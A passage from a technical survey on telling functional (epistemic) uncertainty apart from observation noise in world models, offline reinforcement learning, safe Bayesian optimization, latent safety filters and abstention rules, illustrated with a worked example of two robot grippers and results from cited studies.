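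The experiments used two industrial simulators. On the first, a benchmark modelled on real industrial systems, a policy trained without any risk term had high model bias and high true cost. Its actual costs diverged from its predicted costs after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, predicted and actual costs were similar and the true cost was lower. Setting γ = 0, which removes the penalty for noise, gave the best trade-off between cost and model bias. A simpler penalty, based on the distance to the nearest past data, followed the same pattern but gave a worse trade-off.

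In the second experiment, on a wind turbine simulator, policies with a large noise weight, γ = 7.5, gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects the average cost in noisy states. The appropriate noise weight therefore depends on the system, and a method that penalizes only total variance cannot adjust it separately from the weight on functional uncertainty.

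### Penalties for learning from fixed data

Learning a policy from past data without further trials is called offline reinforcement learning. The agent cannot test an action that looks good only because the model is wrong, so functional uncertainty should count against an action instead of in its favour. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the method MOPO subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's predictive uncertainty from each simulated reward:

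penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Yu and colleagues, who introduced MOPO in 2020, based the uncertainty on the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicted. In principle, the penalty should depend on functional uncertainty instead. Suppose one action has been tried 1,000 times and has a predicted reward of 1.0, a noise standard deviation of 1 and a functional standard deviation of 0.03. Another action has never been tried and has a predicted reward of 1.2, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a functional standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, a penalty for noise gives scores of 0 and 1.1 and selects the untried action. A penalty for functional uncertainty gives scores of 0.97 and 0.2 and selects the familiar one.

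A noise penalty can still work in a nearly deterministic simulator. A network trained with the Gaussian loss predicts a higher variance where its mean fits poorly, and in such a simulator a high predicted variance cannot reflect real noise. Taking the largest predicted variance among several networks also makes the penalty reflect some of their disagreement. But both effects are unreliable far from the data, where the predicted variance need not rise with the error.

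The industrial benchmark of Depeweg and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty, since its policies also learned from fixed data. With only a noise penalty (γ = 4), costs varied less from run to run, but model bias was slightly higher than with the epistemic penalty.

Another option is to stop a simulated rollout once the model becomes too uncertain. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) does this with five prediction heads on a shared recurrent network. Each head trains on its own resampled version of the data, and the variance between their mean predictions determines when to stop. The heads' predicted noise variances do not affect the decision, so a noisy but familiar transition need not end the rollout. However, errors in the shared network affect all five heads, so disagreement between the heads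 may not reveal these errors.

### Recurrent world models

Agents that learn from camera images usually predict a compact code for each image instead of its pixels. The recurrent state space model (RSSM), a widely used design behind the Dreamer agents, keeps a deterministic memory and draws a random code z at every step. Because z is a local latent variable, it represents unpredictable events in the environment rather than different plausible dynamics.

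Some methods use samples from one model as if they came from an ensemble. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several futures from a single stochastic model and rewards the agent for the spread between them. The spread includes any noise the model has learned, so the bonus would not fade in an environment with a noisy TV.

The two main ways to add functional uncertainty are a global code that stays the same throughout a task and an ensemble of networks that predict the next code. In Wang and van Hoof's method, the agent infers a distribution over a global code from a few observed transitions, draws one value and acts on it, as in Thompson sampling. Plan2Explore, which *World Models* also describes, rewards an agent for reaching states where the predictions of such an ensemble differ.

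Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this disagreement reveals errors over a whole rollout. They trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task and a million steps per run, and added an ensemble of five networks. They used the model to predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and simulated body positions.

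The position error grew during the rollouts, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same level. Some of this fall would occur by chance, because Berger and colleagues had picked the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. But this selection cannot explain why disagreement stayed low in the rollouts from familiar states while the error grew.

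Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined rollouts drifting towards situations that are common in the training data, whether or not the real robot would end up there. Disagreement within the ensemble measures uncertainty about what follows from the imagined state. If the robot has fallen over but the rollout shows it running, the networks can agree perfectly about the next stride. When a model predicted joint positions and speeds directly, its predictions instead became unstable and disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the drift as qualitative, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts.

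The imagined rollouts also systematically overestimated rewards, probably because a trained agent is most often in situations where it does well. A penalty for disagreement would not correct this, because disagreement is low in those situations. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent dynamics have to change.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) changes the world model's transition by adding a learned measure of uncertainty to every predicted state. This uncertainty accumulates along the rollout, and the agent gives less weight to imagined experience where it is higher. In tests on four world models against 17 existing uncertainty measures, the learned measure detected changed environments and drifting rollouts that the others mostly missed. These tests show that it can warn of errors, but not that its size matches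 the functional variance.

### Calibration over a whole plan

A dynamics model can be calibrated for one step and overconfident over many. In the cart example, the variance of the first step is 0.02, half from noise and half from w. A model that treats all of it as noise gives correct 95% intervals for the first step. After 30 steps, it predicts a variance of 0.6 when the correct value is 9.3, and its 95% interval contains the cart's position only 38% of the time.

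No single rescaling of the model's standard deviations can correct its predictions at every horizon. Predictions for 30 steps need a factor of 3.9, those for ten steps need a factor of 2.3, and those for one step need no change. Tests of whole rollouts therefore reveal a wrong split between functional uncertainty and noise that tests of single steps cannot detect.

Calibration also depends on the policy. In the industrial benchmark, the same learned model predicted costs well for the policy that avoided epistemic risk but badly for the one that ignored risk. Testing the model on held-out data from the old controller could not have revealed this difference, because those data contain few of the states that the second policy reached.

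Disagreement has no common scale across systems either. The study of rollout truncation set its thresholds separately for each simulated robot. At the same setting, the threshold was 0.081 for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D and 0.133 for a simulated ant.

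## Safety constraints, abstention and physical systems

A safety limit applies to what happens in each trial, so the chance of exceeding it in a single trial depends on the total predictive variance. Over a series of trials, the split between functional uncertainty and observation noise also matters. Suppose a robot must not squeeze a part with a force above 1.0, and its model predicts a mean force of 0.7 for each of two grippers. The robot has used the worn gripper often, but the gripper's force varies from grip to grip, so the functional standard deviation is 0.05 and the noise standard deviation is 0.2. The new gripper is steady, but the robot has hardly used it, so the two values are reversed. For both grippers, the noise is real variation in force, not sensor error.

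The total variance is 0.0425 for both grippers. The table shows the risks if the robot makes ten grips without updating its model.

| | Worn gripper | New gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the limit in one trial | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Expected violations in ten trials | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 50% | 13% |
| Chance of five or more violations | 0.2% | 7% |

The worn gripper's trials are almost independent, so each of the ten is a separate chance of a violation. For the new gripper, all ten results depend largely on its average force, which is unknown. That average is probably low enough that hardly any grip will exceed the limit, but if it is too high, most of them will.

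A single test trial teaches the robot much more about the new gripper:

| Force in the test trial | Worn gripper, chance of exceeding the limit next time | New gripper, chance of exceeding the limit next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.2% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1.0 | 8.5% | 40% |

After the test, the functional standard deviation is 0.049 for both grippers. It fell from 0.2 for the new gripper, whose noise is small, but it was already 0.05 for the worn gripper, whose noise is as large as before.

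### Two ways to get the split wrong

If a model treats functional uncertainty as observation noise, the robot handles an unfamiliar situation as if it were familiar but variable. For example, the robot might use the new gripper but divide its uncertainty between function and noise as it would for the worn one. After a test force of 1.0, it would raise its estimate of the average force only to 0.72, when the correct estimate is 0.98. It would then continue with a stated risk of 8.5% instead of 40%. A supervisor who had planned for an occasional strong grip would be unprepared for many in a row.

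If a model treats observation noise as functional uncertainty, the robot may run tests or ask for help but gain little from either. More trials with the worn gripper barely reduce the risk, and a human who takes over the same gripper faces the same variation. The mistake can also make the model underestimate the risk. If it applies the new gripper's split between functional uncertainty and noise to the worn gripper, one test force of 0.7 lowers the estimated risk to less than 0.001%, while the actual risk is still 7.2%.

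A second test would often expose this mistake, because the difference between two grips has a standard deviation of 0.28 for the worn gripper, while a model with the new gripper's split would predict 0.07. But the robot benefits from the second test only if its model can revise the noise level. Calibration checks on single trials don't reveal either mistake.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

Engineers often use Bayesian optimization to tune the settings of a robot's controller. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every setting tried during tuning to be safe, while ordinary constrained optimization requires this only of the final settings. Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several constraints separate from the performance measure.

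The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to each constraint function g, where g(a) ≥ 0 means that setting a is safe. For the grippers, g is 1.0 minus the average force. The engineer supplies a few settings known to be safe. In the practical version, the algorithm adds every setting for which

μ(a) − β σ(a) ≥ 0

holds for all constraints. Here μ is the predicted mean of g, σ is its functional standard deviation and β is a multiplier. Among the settings in this safe set, the algorithm considers those that might perform best and those that might help enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest bounds.

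With β = 2, the lower bound for the worn gripper is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the algorithm may use it. The lower bound for the new gripper is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the algorithm may not use it, although both grippers have the same 7.3% risk in the next trial. Trials at gentler settings could lower σ enough to bring the new gripper into the safe set. If a programmer supplied the total standard deviation by mistake, the algorithm would exclude both grippers, and no amount of data would return the worn one to the safe set.

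Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries satisfies g(a) ≥ 0. The proof assumes that the initial settings are safe and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also requires a known upper limit B on the function's norm, a number that measures how large and rough the function is relative to the kernel. The multiplier is then

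β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s is the noise level and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about the functions. With B = 1, s = 1, γ = 3 and δ = 0.05, β is 11.6. Bounds this wide would rule out most settings, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments. They note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each round, rather than over the whole run.

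In tests on a small four-rotor drone, the algorithm first used 30 flights to tune two controller settings for a one-metre move. The search range included settings that would crash the drone, but the algorithm tried none that performed below the safety threshold. In later flights around a circle, it used what it had learned at 1 metre per second to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second.

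Another experiment did end in a serious crash. That run constrained only how closely the drone followed its target position, and this constraint favoured aggressive settings that amplified measurement noise. When the researchers added a limit on angular velocity, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. The guarantee covers only the constraints the engineer specified, however well the model separates noise from functional uncertainty.

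Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach to tune a walking robot's controllers for several gaits, in simulation and on hardware (*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*).

### Limits on the average and limits on each outcome

SafeOpt's guarantee applies to g(a), the average over the noise, rather than to each outcome. Even if the robot knew that the worn gripper's average force was exactly 0.7, SafeOpt would classify the gripper as safe, although 6.7% of its grips would exceed the limit.

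If the scatter is only sensor error, a limit on g is appropriate, because the true force never exceeds 1.0. If the scatter is physical, the limit has to apply to each outcome. In the first drone experiment, most of the noise was real variation between flights, caused by differences in the drone's starting position.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) defines safe optimization more strictly, requiring every noisy outcome to stay within its limit. For ordinary constrained optimization, it requires only that an outcome stay within the limit with at least a chosen probability. Applying the probabilistic rule to one trial requires only the total variance, and at 95% both grippers fail it.

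A rule for a series of trials must also separate functional uncertainty from observation noise. To keep the chance of any violation in ten trials below 5%, the predicted mean force could be at most about 0.47 for the worn gripper and 0.59 for the new one. The worn gripper therefore needs a gentler setting, even though SafeOpt favors that gripper.

Some methods estimate the noise at each setting and try to avoid noisy settings. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021) model the mean and the noise variance as two unknown functions and search for a setting with a high return and low noise. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (Koenig, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) applies this risk aversion to safe controller tuning. Avoiding noisy settings makes constraint violations less likely, but it does not by itself keep their probability below a stated limit.

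### When the safety bounds fail

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, identify two problems with SafeOpt in practice. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb such as β = 2, which removes the guarantee. The theoretical multiplier requires the limit B, which they know of no way to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their numerical experiments, the true function crossed bounds computed with rules of thumb, and setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

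Their alternative derives safety from two quantities that engineers can more often estimate: the largest possible noise and the fastest rate at which the function can change. Suppose a grip at one setting gives a reading of 0.7, the noise never exceeds 0.1, and the average force changes by at most 0.5 per unit of the setting. The average force at a distance d is then at most

0.7 + 0.1 + 0.5d

so every setting within 0.4 units keeps the average below 1.0. If the noise is physical and every grip must stay below the limit, another 0.1 has to be added and the distance shrinks to 0.2. The Gaussian process then only guides the search, so an error in its split can waste trials but cannot make the robot try an unsafe setting. This protection is lost if either of the engineer's limits is wrong.

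The noise model is another weak point. Most safe algorithms assume constant noise without heavy tails, as Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. They derive bounds that also hold when the noise varies with the setting or has heavy tails, and test their algorithm by tuning the controller of a simulated robot arm.

An incorrect noise level also affects σ. Suppose the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but the modeller sets the noise to 0.05. After one reading, the model gives a functional standard deviation of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.14. The safe set then expands too soon, because the model treats one noisy reading as nearly exact.

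### Safety filters on learned world models

A safety filter checks each action that a controller or human operator proposes and overrides it if it could lead to an unavoidable failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on a world model that predicts the future from camera images. The filter estimates, for each predicted state, how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. They used the filter on a real robot arm to prevent sweets from spilling out of a bag.

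The filter depends on the world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that heads for a dangerous area missing from the training data. In the world model's prediction, the car jumps to a safe place as it enters the area, so the filter detects no danger.

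Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high functional uncertainty as a failure in its own right. An ensemble of probabilistic networks predicts the next state. The uncertainty score is the epistemic part of an entropy decomposition like that of Depeweg and colleagues, but it uses a different entropy that is easier to compute. The score measures how much the networks disagree relative to the noise they predict. If two networks' means differ by 0.1, the score is 0.001 when both predict a noise standard deviation of 1, and 0.69 when both predict 0.01.

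Seo and colleagues set the threshold using held-out data so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar transitions.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions. The last three filters add an uncertainty trigger to the filter that avoids only known failures.

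| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Variance of predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe's score | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe overrode about the same share of actions as the filter triggered by noise but had fewer failures, which supports using functional uncertainty to decide when to intervene. The comparison with the variance of predicted means is weaker evidence about the difference between functional uncertainty and noise, because that variance is also functional. Seo and colleagues call it total uncertainty, but it leaves out the noise that the networks predict. Using it gave slightly fewer failures than using UNISafe's score but much more often stopped the robot from finishing.

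In the hardware test, a robot arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 attempts, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. A trigger for unfamiliar situations can therefore help on a real robot, but the test did not compare functional uncertainty with noise or total variance.

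Seo and colleagues acknowledge that UNISafe doesn't account for noise when assessing safety. Such a filter could stop the new gripper and let the worn one continue, even though their risks in the next trial are equal. Seo and colleagues also warn that the separate ensemble may not capture the world model's errors. A threshold on disagreement would miss the drift that Berger and colleagues found in imagined rollouts.

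### When a model should abstain

A model can also avoid errors by declining to predict and passing the case to someone else. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proves which cases it should decline. The risk at each input is the prediction's expected loss, which is the sum of A, the loss that noise would cause even with the best possible prediction, and E, the reducible error, or regret. With squared error, A is the noise variance and E is the squared difference between the prediction and f(x).

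Suppose the model should accept as many cases as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of the accepted cases within set limits. The best rule is to accept a case if

(1 − λ) A + λ E ≤ τ

where λ lies between ½ and 1 and depends on the two limits, as does the threshold τ. If only risk is constrained, λ is ½ and the rule uses the total. If only regret is constrained, λ is 1 and noise does not count at all. Reducible error never gets less weight than noise, because it uses up both allowances while noise uses up only the allowance for risk.

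If we use the functional variance as the expected reducible error, the two grippers both score 0.021 with λ = ½. With λ = 1, the worn gripper scores 0.0025 and the new one 0.04, so the robot should decline the new one first. The right choice of λ depends on what happens after the model declines. If an expert takes over and faces the same noise, declining can avoid only the reducible error, so regret is the natural measure. If declining cancels the action, it also avoids the error from noise, so risk is the better measure.

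The theorem uses the true values of A and E, so a deployed model has to estimate them. The posterior risk of Wizgall and colleagues instead uses averages over plausible functions.

Paplhám and colleagues then tested fourteen uncertainty methods on images that several people had labelled. They treated the spread of the labels as the true noise, which let them calculate the regret. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret and compared this ranking with those from other common tests. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Where a cell has two values, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones and the second is for unfamiliar images that are very different.

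| Ranking by regret compared with | Everyday objects | Specialist images, median of five datasets | Apparent age of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by regret after retraining | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Declining cases to reduce risk | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting unfamiliar images | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64, 0.47 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at deciding when to abstain. Even the true regret was a poor guide to choosing which images to label, because it measures the error at only one input. On the specialist images it did about as well as random choice or worse, and on the faces it beat random choice but generally not simpler scores such as the entropy of the prediction.

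The rankings for risk and regret agreed because images with high risk also tended to have high regret. On one set of tree photographs, where most of the risk came from noise, the correlation between risk and regret was only 0.25. Separate estimates of A and E should help most in such cases. But on the two datasets where risk and regret differed clearly, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better of the two estimates alone. Current methods apparently don't separate A and E well enough to benefit much from the theorem.

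These results are mainly about human disagreement over image categories. The age data are closest to regression, but disagreement about how old a face looks is a different kind of noise from variation in a gripper's force.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Bayesian optimization is widely used in practice. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used it to tune robots and other controlled systems on real hardware, and they report that Google's optimization service has handled more than 70 million problems. This shows that the method is useful, but not that it works because it separates noise from functional uncertainty.

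The review also cites a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, who reported safety violations caused by incorrect Gaussian process settings. An incorrect noise level could have this effect, but so could a length scale that is too long or a prior variance that is too small. The study therefore does not establish that the violations came from confusing functional uncertainty with observation noise. The drone crash was caused by a missing constraint, so it does not show that this confusion leads to safety failures either.

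*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on pulse signals of the kind smartwatches record. The tasks were to detect atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and to estimate blood pressure. The best method depended on the task, on how the model expressed its uncertainty, and on whether the test assessed reliability over all patients or within smaller groups. For blood pressure, the ensembles and dropout models reported the sum of the noise and functional variances, so the comparison tested that total. The study used recorded signals and did not track patient outcomes.

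The split would matter to a doctor deciding how to respond to an uncertain estimate. Suppose the error in a blood pressure estimate has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. If the error comes from independent noise in each reading, averaging ten readings lowers the standard deviation to about 2.5 mmHg. If it arises because the model has not learned from similar patients, averaging leaves the standard deviation at 8 mmHg, and the patient needs a cuff measurement. Bench and colleagues did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they see the two uncertainties separately.

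A single accident could not show that confusing functional uncertainty with observation noise was to blame, because both grippers have the same 7.3% chance of exceeding the limit in the first trial. Repeating the trial would help, because after one violation the chance of another in the next trial is about 9% for the worn gripper and 74% for the new one. Investigators would also need a record of the model's separate estimates of uncertainty and noise at the time, and evidence that separating the two correctly would have led to a different action.
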